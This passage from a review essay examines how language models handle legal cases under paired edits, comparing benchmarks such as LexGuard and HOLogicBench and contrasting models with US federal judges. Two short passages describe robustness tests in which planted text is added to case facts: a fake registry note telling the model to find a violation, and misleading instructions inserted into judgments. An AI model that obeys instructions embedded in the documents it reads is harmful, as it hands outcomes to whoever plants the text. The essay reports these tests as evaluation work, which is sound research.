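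The models named the correct authority in 67 to 100 percent of their answers. This isn't very informative, because the prompt told them to name it and the question already contained it in most of the tasks. The verdict changed much less often, in 30 to 77 percent of the human rights and US Supreme Court cases. But the same verdict can be correct both times, such as "no violation" when a prison's conduct violated neither article, or possibly "violation" when guards beat a prisoner and also read his private letters without justification.

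The test gives a clear result only when the correct answers differ, for example when a court found a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3. Only two verdicts are possible, so a model that gives the same one twice must then be wrong once. Sadhu and colleagues therefore reran five models on such cases. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the verdict changed, for the original sample and for the cases with different correct answers.

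| Model | Human rights: original | Answers differ | US Supreme Court: original | Answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33 | 48 | 43 | 33 |
| Qwen3-14B | 31 | 52 | 30 | 37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 53 | 54 | 52 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41 | 21 | 33 | 47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 37 | 43 | 60 | 67 |

In the "answers differ" columns, a model that answered both questions correctly every time would score 100 percent, and tossing a coin would average 50 percent. The best result, 67 percent for Gemma on the US cases, is not clearly better than chance in a sample of 30. These figures are upper limits on pair accuracy, because a model can change its verdict in the wrong direction by finding a violation of Article 3 and none of Article 8. On the confidentiality agreements, the verdict changed in 50 to 67 percent of the clean cases, but each model had only 10 to 12 of them.

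The US Supreme Court task provides less evidence about whether models rely on legal authority than the human rights task does. The models had to decide whether an opinion mainly concerned criminal procedure or, in the other version, economic activity. These are subject categories, not rules that a court applies, so a wrong answer is a classification error.

In another task, Sadhu and colleagues replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe" and left the rest of the passage unchanged. The model had to choose which of five holdings fitted the passage. Its choice changed in 0 to 22 percent of cases, the lowest rate in the study. This edit, though, should not change the correct answer, because the surrounding text still describes what the court decided. A low rate of change is therefore desirable and doesn't show that a model ignores precedent.

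Some changes in the main test could be reactions to wording. When Sadhu and colleagues reworded the human rights question without changing the article, 14 to 23 percent of the verdicts changed. When they replaced the real article with a placeholder that had no legal standing, 10 to 52 percent changed. They treat the second result as a measure of general instability, but it is hard to interpret that way because nobody can violate a provision that doesn't exist. The verdict arguably should change whenever the facts violate the real article, as they did in half the sample.

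They also added a fake registry note to the facts, instructing the model to find a violation. Five models gave that verdict in 73 to 96 percent of cases, but the verdict differed from the same model's answer without the note in only 19 to 41 percent. Many of the verdicts would have been "violation" anyway, so the smaller figures are the better estimate of the note's influence.

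## Can a model pass both kinds of edit in one test?

The evidence so far suggests that a model can partly pass both kinds of edit. On short constructed cases, GPT-5.2 lists most of the right statutes both after edits that should change which statutes apply and after edits that should not. On real judgments, it rarely gives the same list after someone adds misleading text. Neither result shows how often it handles both kinds of edit correctly in the same case.

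Testing both matters because training a model to do better on one kind of edit can make it worse on the other. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found this in programs that classify images. Developers had trained the programs to ignore tiny changes because attackers could use such changes to cause errors. The programs then also ignored small changes that, to human eyes, turned the picture into something else. Some had a mathematical proof that small changes would not alter their answer, which guaranteed a mistake in these cases because the correct answer had changed.

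Language models can have the same problem. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) gave leading models of the time 50 programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. After the researchers deleted nine-tenths of the text, the models still passed 85 percent of the time, presumably because they remembered the problems. They would therefore have scored well on a test of stability alone. But when the researchers changed "max" to "min", which reverses the task, only 54 percent of the answers reflected the change.

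### Two tests on different cases

Chen and colleagues test the two abilities mostly on separate material. To test edits to the facts, they use their 8,000 constructed pairs. Each record contains both texts, the template and the rules applied to it, the kinds of edit, and the statute labels described earlier, which are separate for each suspect. To test stability, they add misleading instructions to real judgments from LeCaRDv2 and LEEC. These instructions do not change which statutes are correct.

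The table gives the results in percent. Every row uses GPT-5.2, and the last one adds LexGuard, the system that Chen and colleagues propose.

| Method | Factual edits: overall score | Label-changing pairs only | "Statute correctness" | Misleading text: same answer | Misleading text: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 72.4 | 74.3 | 69.1 | 5.7 | 40.1 |
| With step-by-step prompt | 73.4 | 75.0 | 70.8 | 4.0 | 42.1 |
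| With worked examples | 73.6 | 73.6 | 73.6 | 7.4 | 44.9 |
| LexGuard | 81.0 | 83.5 | 77.0 | 26.0 | 55.9 |

The second column uses the appendix's definition of change alignment, so it is an average score against the new statutes rather than the share of answers that changed.

The "statute correctness" column is probably mislabelled and shows the score on label-preserving pairs. Chen and colleagues define it as the share of label-changing pairs with exactly the right set of statutes. About 60 percent of the pairs in their published breakdown are label-changing. If the overall score averages all pairs, GPT-5.2 must have scored about 69 on the label-preserving pairs, because 0.6 × 74.3 + 0.4 × 69.4 = 72.3. The same calculation gives about 71, 74 and 77 for the other three rows. All four results are within half a point of the figures in the "statute correctness" column.

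If that is right, GPT-5.2 did slightly better when the statutes should have changed than when they should have stayed the same. Nothing here suggests that it simply repeats its first answer. But these are averages with partial credit, so we can't work out its pair accuracy from them.

With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-5.2 had to compare the original facts with the edited ones and decide whether the change was legally material. This is much easier than an ordinary paired test, in which the model is given one version at a time. Even so, the prompt raised the score on label-changing pairs by less than one point. GPT-5.2's errors therefore probably came less from overlooking the edit than from choosing the wrong articles.

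The low stability on real judgments is harder to interpret. A judgment in these collections has about five applicable statutes, and an answer counts as changed if any item in the list changes. Such lists vary between runs even when the text is identical. Chen and colleagues don't report how often answers change when the same text is run again, so we can't tell how much of the instability came from the added text.

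### LexGuard: two advocates and a logic solver

In LexGuard, the language model reads the case, but a logic solver decides whether a statute applies. (A solver is a program that works out whether a set of conditions can all be true together. LexGuard uses one called Z3.)

Before a new case arrives, language models convert each article into rules of the form "if these conditions hold, the sentence lies in this range". Automatic checks look for rules that contradict one another or cover too much, and tests on known cases check whether the right rules apply. Then, for each new case, one copy of the model reads it as a prosecutor and another as a defence lawyer. Each extracts facts and proposes statutes. The system matches the facts to the statutes' conditions, and the solver discards any statute whose conditions fail. If the two sides' facts conflict, the solver identifies the conflict and the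 system goes back to the text. A final copy of the model writes the judgment.

For the 2-gram sale, the solver checks the rules of Article 347 from most to least severe. The rules for large quantities, for 10 to 50 grams, and for small quantities in serious circumstances don't apply, which leaves the sentencing range of up to three years. For a 12-gram sale, the rule for 10 to 50 grams would apply and the solver would stop.

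None of these rules mentions the defendant's sex, wealth or other extra-legal factors, so if two versions of a case produce the same extracted facts, the solver must select the same statutes for both. A model that answers directly lacks this guarantee, but the guarantee doesn't cover the extraction itself. The two advocates read the whole text, so a mention of the defendant's poverty could still affect which facts they report. The solver also doesn't fully determine the final sentence. In the Nanchang case, it allowed anything up to three years and the model chose two.

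The extraction step can also introduce facts that the text doesn't support, as it did with the earlier conviction in that case. One prompt tells the model to "choose the most reasonable default" when information is missing, and the solver then treats the guess like any other fact. Another published prompt, for the defence lawyer's choice of statutes, tells the lawyer to support the prosecution. This may be only a misprint, but if the experiments used that wording, the two sides were less opposed than the design requires.

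### How much does the solver help?

On ordinary cases, LexGuard mainly helps by listing fewer statutes that don't apply. In LeCaRDv2, its precision on specific provisions was 81 percent, compared with 71 percent for GPT-5.2 alone, but its recall was lower, at 77 percent compared with 81. F1 rose from 75.5 to 79.0. For general provisions such as Article 67, F1 rose from 31 to 39, which is still low. The typical error in sentence length (root mean square) fell from 14.5 months to 12.7.

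The solver seems to be essential. When Chen and colleagues removed only the solver, F1 on specific provisions fell to 61.0, well below the 69.9 that GPT-5.2 scored alone in that experiment. But GPT-5.2 alone scored 75.5 on the same collection in the main comparison. This 5.6-point difference is larger than LexGuard's 3.5-point lead there, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

LexGuard's clearest gain was on groups of easily confused statutes. When a group contained an applicable article, LexGuard chose exactly the right ones 89 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.2 alone. Most of the improvement came from omitting fewer applicable articles. The groups in which LexGuard made errors have only three or four cases each in the breakdown. In three of these groups, including smuggling, it missed the right article every time. One of the three is labeled "drug storage" but consists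 of Articles 363 and 364, which concern obscene material.

LexGuard's predecessor had a less convincing result. *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (2025) introduced L4M, a similar system built on GPT-4o. After an edit, L4M listed 56.3 percent of the statutes whose applicability had changed, compared with 50.7 percent for GPT-4o alone and 55.9 percent for DeepSeek V3 alone. This measure does not penalise wrong answers, so it favours models that list many statutes. DeepSeek V3 was one of them, since only about a tenth of the general provisions it named on real cases were correct. Read literally, the formula even credits a model for naming a statute that the edit has made inapplicable.

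LexGuard uses about ten model calls per case, takes 107 seconds and costs about 8 US cents. A court could afford that, although a model edited with PROSE answers in a single pass. LexGuard is less convenient for a tester, because running both versions of all 8,000 pairs once would cost about $1,300 and take 20 days if the cases ran one after another.

### What do the scores rest on?

The published breakdown of the factual edits covers only 296 records, and LexGuard's headline score probably comes from these rather than all 8,000. Averaging the breakdown over the cases LexGuard answered gives 80.9, almost exactly the 81.0 in the main table. If a record with two kinds of edit appears in two rows, there are fewer than 296 distinct pairs.

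| Kind of edit | Records | Statutes should change | LexGuard, general provisions | LexGuard, specific provisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 98 | 69.4% | 83.9% | 80.9% |
| Expression | 65 | 41.5% | 88.2% | 78.1% |
| General provision | 49 | 75.5% | 85.5% | 81.0% |
| Noise | 29 | 55.2% | 83.6% | 75.9% |
| Mental state and role | 24 | 29.2% | 91.2% | 51.2% |
| Amount | 18 | 50.0% | 93.5% | 62.5% |
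| Consequence | 13 | 92.3% | 88.5% | 59.0% |

LexGuard scored 81 overall, compared with 72 for GPT-5.2 alone, but the scores exclude 35 of the 296 records because LexGuard returned no answer for them. Counting those records as failures would lower its score to 71, slightly below GPT-5.2's. That comparison may be too harsh, because a crash is a different problem from a legal error, and Chen and colleagues don't say how many answers GPT-5.2 failed to return.

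Oddly, the labels also mark the statutes as changing in about half of the "noise" and expression records, probably because these records, like the bribery record described earlier, combine several edits. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by instructing the model that writes their edits to change only one element of the offence.

Edits to mental state and role often decide a case, yet the labels change in only 7 of 24. Combined edits can't easily explain this, because adding edits to a record usually makes a change in the statutes more likely. It's more probable that many edits in this category don't alter the legal position. In the bribery record, for example, the intermediary and the benefit add no article.

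Some of the labels may also be wrong. An official who accepts money without demanding it commits bribery under Article 385 only if there is a benefit for the giver. If the original case lacked that element, adding it should have made Article 385 apply. If the case already had it, the edit was not decisive.

LexGuard also did worst on the provisions that depend most on the facts of the offence. On edits to mental state and role, it scored 91 percent on general provisions but only 51 percent on specific ones, which define the crime. Its scores for specific provisions were also low after edits to amounts and consequences. The samples are small, but the low scores matter because the solver is meant to check these conditions.

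The results provide little evidence about fairness. Chen and colleagues report that LexGuard reduces "bias magnitude" from 9.0 to 2.4 points, and they conclude that it limits the influence of irrelevant attributes. But this number measures how much a model's score differs between kinds of edit, and no category in the breakdown consists of changes to a defendant's sex, ethnicity or wealth. The comparison group is the "noise" and expression edits, about half of which change the correct statutes.

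The stability scores rest on even less data. The breakdown has eight groups of 30 to 38 pairs, and LexGuard answered only 5 to 11 percent of each group correctly before misleading text was added. Those percentages imply two to four correct answers per group and 26 in total, 17 of which became wrong after the text was added. A single error more or less could move a group's failure rate by 25 to 50 percentage points.

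The results for these groups also don't match the main results. In the main table, LexGuard was right both before and after the added text in 15.7 percent of cases. But in the breakdown, it was right after the added text in at most 5.7 percent of any group, and it can't be right both times more often than it is right afterwards. The main F1 of 55.9 is also well above the highest figure for any group, 35.0. Chen and colleagues may have used different cases or a different scoring method for the main table, but they don't explain the discrepancy. The claim that LexGuard makes GPT-5.2 more stable is therefore much weaker than it appears from the main table.

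### Giving every case a decisive edit and a control

A stricter design makes both kinds of edit to the same case. *HOLogicBench* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for 250 selected cases, 138 on law and 112 on a university's rules for reimbursing expenses. Each case has three versions: the original, one with a decisive edit that changes the correct answer, and one with a control edit that doesn't. Each edit changes exactly one fact and leaves the rules the same.

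The law cases come from ten sets of 26 to 32 rules. Five sets are simplified from Chinese criminal law, and five are fictional so that models can't rely on what they remember. In each set, facts establish intermediate concepts, the concepts trigger articles, and further rules decide which article prevails if two conflict. To edit a case, the researchers switched one fact between true and false and computed the new outcome. They kept a case only if it allowed both kinds of edit. The decisive fact also had to appear in every reference explanation of the original answer, so that the same conclusion couldn't be reached without it.

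Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, then verified the outcome of all three versions of every law case. This makes the labels much more certain than those of Chen and colleagues. The text comes from a shared template, and the prompt includes the rules but doesn't identify the version.

Wu and colleagues use five scores:

| Score | Definition |
|---|---|
| Original accuracy | Share of originals answered correctly |
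| Decisive-edit accuracy | Share of decisive edits answered correctly |
| Conditional success | Among cases with a correct original answer, share also correct after the decisive edit |
| All three correct | Share of cases with all three versions answered correctly |
| Control failure | Share of cases in which the answer changes after the control edit, or either answer is missing |

The fourth score comes closest to measuring whether a model can pass both kinds of edit. A model that always repeats its first answer scores zero, and so does one that changes its answer after every edit. Conditional success is easier to misread. If a model answers 100 of the 250 originals correctly, and also answers 80 of those 100 correctly after the decisive edit, its conditional success is 80 percent, but it got both versions right in only 32 percent of all cases. Neither control failure nor invariance penalises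 a model for giving the same wrong answer twice.

Wu and colleagues ran this test on GLM-5.3-Flash and on MiniMax-M3 with and without its reasoning mode, and concluded that language models remain vulnerable to changes in a single fact. Models also had trouble applying the rules to unedited cases, averaging 54 percent across 16 configurations on the full benchmark of 1,379 cases. The best configuration reached 66 percent. A model that gets only two-thirds of the originals right can't get all three versions right in more than two-thirds of cases, however well it responds to edits.

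Random variation between runs probably caused some of the failures. Each model answered each version once, and MiniMax-M3 ran at a temperature of 1.0. GLM-5.3-Flash ran at 0, but several hosting companies supplied its answers, so the comparison between the two models isn't quite even.

The control edit in HOLogicBench also differs from the paraphrase control that Yang and colleagues recommend, which keeps every fact the same. The HOLogicBench control changes a fact that does not matter, so it tests whether the model can recognise that the fact is irrelevant. If the model's answer changes, it may have misjudged the fact or only reacted to the new words.

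A model could pass all three versions without working through every rule. In an earlier version of the study, which called the benchmark HOLMES, accuracy on law cases did not consistently fall as the number of conflicting rules grew, but the models' explanations covered a shrinking share of the rules needed to resolve the conflicts. The models often seemed to find one overriding rule and go straight to the answer. This isn't always a fault, since a judge who accepts a complete defence may not need to discuss the rest. But it means that correct answers are evidence about which facts affect the outcome and don't prove that the reasoning was complete.

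### What can each design establish?

A failure in HOLogicBench is easier to interpret than one in the suite by Chen and colleagues. HOLogicBench gives the model the rules, changes only one fact, and derives the correct answer by proof. When GPT-5.2's choice of statutes for a constructed bribery case in the other suite is marked wrong, the model may have missed the edit, failed to recall the article, or correctly answered a mislabeled case.

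Success in HOLogicBench is weaker evidence of how a model would handle real court cases. Its rules contain no terms that lawyers dispute, and its facts are stated clearly, with no conflicting witnesses or long judgment to search. Wu and colleagues warn that a formal proof shows only what follows from the rules as written, not whether those rules capture the real law. Their main scores also combine law cases with expenses claims, so a model could have a high average without being good at the law cases. The suite by Chen and colleagues is closer to legal work because it uses actual Chinese statutes and requires the model to find the right ones.

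For some provisions, a tester could combine the strengths of both kinds of edit. Suppose the original case involves 8 grams of methamphetamine. Changing the amount to 12 grams crosses the 10-gram threshold in Article 347, while changing it to 4 grams doesn't. Both edits change only one number, by 4 grams, and a program can compute the sentencing range for each version. The tester should then score the range rather than the exact term.

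## How do human judges do on the same pairs?

In two experiments, US federal judges decided edited versions of a case, and language models later decided the same versions. The judges responded less to the governing law than most of the models did. In the clearest comparison, a car accident case, the judges applied the designated law 52 percent of the time and GPT-5 applied it every time. Legal scholars disagree about whether this makes GPT-5 the better judge, because a judge may have good reasons to depart from a rule.

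### One edit that should matter and one that should not

Both experiments use a *factorial design*, in which the researchers vary several features of a case and test every combination. One feature is legally decisive, so changing it should change the ruling. Another, how sympathetic a party seems, should make no difference. Two features with two values each give four versions of the case. Testing all four also shows whether the features interact, such as whether sympathy sways judges only when the law favours the other side.

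A language model can decide every version of a case because it keeps no memory between runs. A human judge who had read one version would notice the edit in another, so each judge decides only one, and the researchers compare groups of judges. They therefore can't calculate pair accuracy for an individual judge, and differences among the judges add noise to the comparison.

### A war crimes appeal

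Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, gave federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real case from the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had supplied an army that attacked civilians, and the trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting its crimes. The question on appeal was whether this offence requires aid "specifically directed" at the crimes. Each judge received one of two real precedents. One held that the aid need not be specifically directed, which supports affirming the conviction, and the other held that it must be, which supports reversing it.

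The researchers also replaced the real general with one of two fictional defendants. Ante Horvat, a Croat, deeply regretted the violence and helped lead a reconciliation commission after the war. Borislav Vuković, a Serb, ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. These details shouldn't affect the ruling, although a judge could arguably read remorse as a sign that the defendant had lacked criminal intent.

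Spamann and Klöhn later gave the case to 91 law students, and Posner and Saran gave it to GPT-4o in *Judge AI*. The table shows the percentage of each group that affirmed the conviction, calculated from the published regression results and differences between the groups.

| Precedent supports | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirming | Sympathetic | 40 | 91 | 100 |
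| Affirming | Unsympathetic | 100 | 92 | 96 |
| Reversing | Sympathetic | 83 | 60 | 80 |
| Reversing | Unsympathetic | 88 | 61 | 72 |

The judges affirmed 93 percent of the time for the unsympathetic defendant and 56 percent for the sympathetic one, a gap of 37 points. The gap was 45 points in Spamann and Klöhn's original paper, before they corrected the data for three judges who had voted one way and written reasons for the other. Precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors had predicted it would matter more than the defendant's character.

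These results rest on only 31 judges. Judging by the percentages, each group had six to ten judges, and six of the eight votes to reverse came from the group of ten who had the sympathetic defendant and a precedent for affirming. With the other precedent, the defendant's character made almost no difference. But *Judges in the Lab*, a much larger experiment on an international criminal appeal, had a similar result. It tested 299 judges from seven countries, including China and the United States, and estimated that precedent had less effect than legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. Holste and Spamann (2023), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, note that few experiments measure the effect of law on judges directly, and call the effect they find "puzzlingly weak".

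None of the judges' written reasons mentioned sympathy, despite its effect on their decisions, and 61 percent cited the precedent. A reader of those reasons alone would have concluded that the judges were following the law.

Much like the students, GPT-4o responded to the precedent and did not distinguish significantly between the two defendants. Posner and Saran call this *formalism*, deciding by legal rules and precedents alone. *Legal realism* is the view that judges also respond to morality, policy and the people in front of them, whatever their written reasons suggest.

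GPT-4o was a formalist only in comparison with the judges. If we treat the precedent as deciding the case, GPT-4o was right 98 percent of the time when the precedent supported affirming but only 24 percent when it supported reversing. So GPT-4o was right on both cases in at most 24 percent of the pairs that differ only in the precedent. Posner and Saran suggest that it may be biased toward affirming because appeal courts affirm most decisions. The precedent was persuasive rather than binding, so a ruling against it wasn't necessarily a legal error.

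Posner and Saran ran each of the four versions 25 times at a temperature of 0.7. They used the same 25 seeds for each version, numbers that are supposed to fix the model's random choices, so that only the edit would differ. But when they later repeated all 100 runs with the same seeds, 24 outcomes changed. About 20 would have changed if the seeds had no effect, so the seeds did little to hold the randomness constant.

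### A car accident and a limit on damages

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a more ordinary dispute and 50 minutes to decide it. Beatrice Parker was badly injured in a car that her friend Gary Rodgers was driving. A court had valued her pain, disfigurement and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law had no cap, so each judge had to decide which state's law applied.

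The researchers varied three features, which gave eight versions:

- **The court.** A court in Wyoming applies the law of the state where the accident happened. This is a *rule*, with little room for judgment. A court in South Dakota applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. This is a *standard*, which leaves more room. The researchers took it to mean the state where both friends lived at the time.
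- **The accident.** It happened in Kansas while both friends lived in Nebraska, or the reverse. Swapping the two states changes the correct answer in either court.
- **The people.** Either Parker or Rodgers was the more sympathetic, through details such as working as a paramedic or dealing drugs.

Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 the same documents word for word in a single prompt, without the summaries that GPT-4o had needed for the long war crimes judgments. The table combines the versions that differ only in who was sympathetic.

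| Court | Accident in | Designated law | Judges who applied it | GPT-5 runs that applied it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Kansas (cap) | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Nebraska (no cap) | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska (no cap) | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas (cap) | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

Comparing the judges' 52 percent with GPT-5's 100 percent slightly exaggerates the gap. GPT-5 decided every version equally often, but only 13 of the 61 judges decided a case under the Wyoming rule, which judges followed more often. Weighting the eight versions equally raises the judges' score to 61 percent.

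The judges clearly preferred Nebraska law, and so full compensation, choosing it 69 percent of the time. A group that chose Nebraska at that rate whatever the law required would have scored about 52 percent, as the judges did, even though that score looks like the result of coin tossing. Klerman and Spamann had already reported in their 2021 draft of the paper that many judges chose full compensation where the law seemed to require the cap. In a summary that Lutzi (2023) published on the blog *Conflict of Laws*, the two researchers add that judges in South Dakota tended to apply the law of the accident state, as if they were in Wyoming. That habit can't explain all the South Dakota results, because 16 of the 25 judges there whose accident happened in Kansas rejected Kansas law.

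The sympathy effect from the war crimes appeal didn't reappear. The judges applied the cap in 33 percent of cases when the driver was sympathetic and 29 percent when the injured passenger was. But *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2017) reports that a wide range of experiments and field studies show that judges rule more favourably toward litigants they find sympathetic. The effect evidently depends on the case, so neither experiment gives a general rate of human bias.

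GPT-5's result held up in several checks. GPT-5 followed the designated law in every run, even after Posner and Saran told it that it was in an experiment and named the features they had varied. It couldn't identify the study that the documents came from, and several times attributed them to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's cap in 2019, after the experiment with the judges, but GPT-5's answers still described Kansas as having a cap, as the documents did. This suggests that it relied on the documents and not on later law that may have been in its training data.

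### Other models

Posner and Saran repeated both experiments with other models. They ran most models on the war crimes appeal at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. Where the results differ, the table gives the 0.7 result first. "Reversed" means the effect went opposite to the expected direction.

| Model | War crimes: precedent effect | War crimes: sympathy effect | Car accident: followed the law |
|---|---|---|---|
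| GPT-5 | Not tested | Not tested | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | No | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | Reversed / no | 92% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | No | 90% |
| o4-mini | Yes | No | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Not tested | Not tested | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Yes | Yes | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | Reversed / yes | No / yes | 50% |

GPT-4.1 scored 50 percent on the car accident because it always followed the South Dakota standard and never the Wyoming rule, not because it answered randomly. It therefore chose the law of the state where the friends lived every time. If the test had used only South Dakota courts, GPT-4.1 would have had a perfect score. Changing only the court exposes the problem, because GPT-4.1 gets one version right and the other wrong in every such pair.

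Posner and Saran attribute the strongest results to "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. But GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, did better than two that are, o4-mini and Llama 4 Maverick.

In *Judge AI*, 12 of the 14 repeat experiments produced affirmance rates closer to the students' than to the judges'. A model that always followed the precedent would differ from the judges by an average of 58 points and from the students by 34 or 35. Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model, differed from the judges by 58 to 60 points and from the students by 33, so it must have followed the precedent almost every time, far more often than the students did.

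Posner and Saran suggest that some newer models showed a sympathy effect because they could read the full documents, while the summaries given to GPT-4o had probably left out the relevant details. But they also report that those details appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

### Why do models fail on the Chinese criminal cases?

GPT-5's perfect score is far better than the results on Chinese criminal law. In CAIL-MC, Qwen3-8B convicted in both versions of 54 percent of the pairs, and in JudiFair, most models changed the sentences they gave after irrelevant edits.

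The choice of model probably explains much of this. Scores on the car accident case alone ranged from 50 to 100 percent with the same documents and question. Qwen3-8B is a small open model, and the newest model in JudiFair dates from January 2025. But a recent model isn't enough by itself, since GPT-5.2 averaged only 72 percent on Chen and colleagues' constructed criminal cases.

The model also receives different documents in the two tests. In the car accident case, it gets findings of fact, a memorandum from each side and the full text of the authorities they cite. The memoranda identify the one disputed question and set out the arguments for both answers. In a CAIL-MC case, it gets a short account of the facts and a charge, and nobody points out that the victim attacked first. Arguments from both sides might therefore help a model notice the decisive fact. They could also mislead it, as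 the defence lawyer in OBJECTION made Qwen overturn more than a third of its correct convictions. Supplying the rules isn't enough either, since HOLogicBench includes them in the prompt and its best model configuration still got a third of the unedited cases wrong.

Choosing between Kansas and Nebraska is also much easier to get completely right than giving a list of statutes and a prison term. If a model has a 95 percent chance of correctly deciding whether each of five statutes applies, and its errors are independent, it gets all five right only 77 percent of the time. This could explain some of GPT-5.2's errors on Chinese statutes, but not the guilty bias in CAIL-MC, where the model also chooses between two answers.

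The guilty bias is more like GPT-4o's results on the war crimes appeal. Most Chinese judgments are convictions and most appeals end in affirmance, and in both tests the models did worst when the decisive edit called for the less common outcome. The car accident case has no comparable default favouring Kansas over Nebraska, except possibly a bias against damage caps, so it may be an easier test of whether a model follows a decisive fact. Gemini 3 Pro's results on the appeal suggest that stronger models can overcome such a default, at least when they are given the precedent.

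The largest difference is in the number of cases. Wang and colleagues tested 1,150 held-out pairs, while GPT-5's 200 runs all concern one dispute. A model that handled 60 percent of all disputes perfectly and failed the others would have a 60 percent chance of a perfect score on a single dispute. More runs on that dispute wouldn't reveal its failures on the others.

The human comparison doesn't apply to the Chinese pairs either. The law students who reviewed CAIL-MC saw both versions and the intended defence, so their approval of a pair doesn't measure how often a judge who saw only one version would decide it correctly.

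### Is a departure from the rule an error?

In the judges' 52 percent figure, every departure from the designated law counts as an error. This formalist view has a strong basis in judicial oaths, which, as Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie point out in *Heart Versus Head* (2015), require judges to put aside their feelings about the litigants. If judges can set a rule aside when they dislike the result, two people with the same claim may get different amounts depending on who hears the case.

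Formalists can also cite bail decisions in New York, where the law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court. In a 2018 study that Posner and Saran discuss, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that a statistical model could cut jailing by 41.9 percent without increasing crime. Many judges also weighed the seriousness of the crime and public safety, which the law excluded. But few areas of law depend on a single measurable risk, so the example supports formalism only for a narrow class of decisions.

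Realists reply that a judge who departs from a rule may be preventing an injustice that its drafters did not foresee. The car accident fits this defence fairly well. The cap would have cut a disfigured woman's compensation by $500,000, and 14 state supreme courts have struck down caps on similar damages. A judge who avoided the cap need not have felt any special sympathy for Parker, since even an unpleasant victim has a claim to full compensation.

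Posner and Saran also doubt that South Dakota law requires the answer the experiment treats as correct. The state's standard lists several connections to consider, including the place of the injury, and the materials describe the shared home state only as "likely" to have the most significant relationship. One judge chose Kansas because the crash, the car rental and the medical treatment all took place there. Under the approach suggested earlier for disputed edits, the South Dakota versions should arguably be labeled "contested". That leaves the Wyoming rule, which 10 of 13 judges (77 percent) followed.

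The judges' written opinions show that discretion can't explain all the departures. Of the 26 South Dakota judges who rejected the designated law, 14 wrote that the two friends lived in different states. They counted a move made after the accident, although the law depends on where people lived at the time of the accident. Even if the other 12 used their discretion properly, 14 of the 48 South Dakota judges, or 29 percent, relied on a mistake that no theory of judging justifies. GPT-4o made the same mistake in 12 of its 21 wrong decisions. In Wyoming, by contrast, two of the three judges who departed from the rule openly invoked a public policy exception, which is much closer to what realists defend.

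The judges' decisions in the war crimes appeal are harder to defend on realist grounds. A judge may reject a persuasive precedent after finding its reasoning weak, but that doesn't explain why the defendant's conduct after the war should matter. Remorse is a reason for a lighter sentence, but the appeal was about guilt. Since no judge mentioned the defendant's character, the losing side had no chance to respond to it.

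Posner still thinks the resemblance to students counts against the models. "Would you want law students to be judges?" he asked in an April 2026 lecture, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* The argument is weaker than it sounds, because students who lack experience in running trials, assessing witnesses and much else could still be better than experienced judges at ignoring whether a defendant is likeable. The comparison also hardly fits Gemini 3 Pro, which followed precedent far more strictly than the students did.

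A developer who wanted a realist judge couldn't easily get one by prompting. Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to take a legal realist approach to the case with a sympathetic general and a precedent for affirming, but it still affirmed the conviction and gave policy reasons for the rule. Telling it that real judges consider sympathy didn't produce a sympathy effect either. Asking it to assess the ruling as a legal scholar did produce one, but in the opposite direction from the human judges, because GPT-4o agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic.

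The dispute also affects paired tests without human judges, because a court decision used as a gold outcome may depart from the rule where the judge thought doing so was just. If a court gave a remorseful thief less than the statutory minimum and a tester then edits the amount stolen, the original case's label is the sentence the judge gave, while the edited case's label is the sentence the rule requires. A strictly formalist model would fail the original case, and a model that had learned to imitate judges could fail the edited one.
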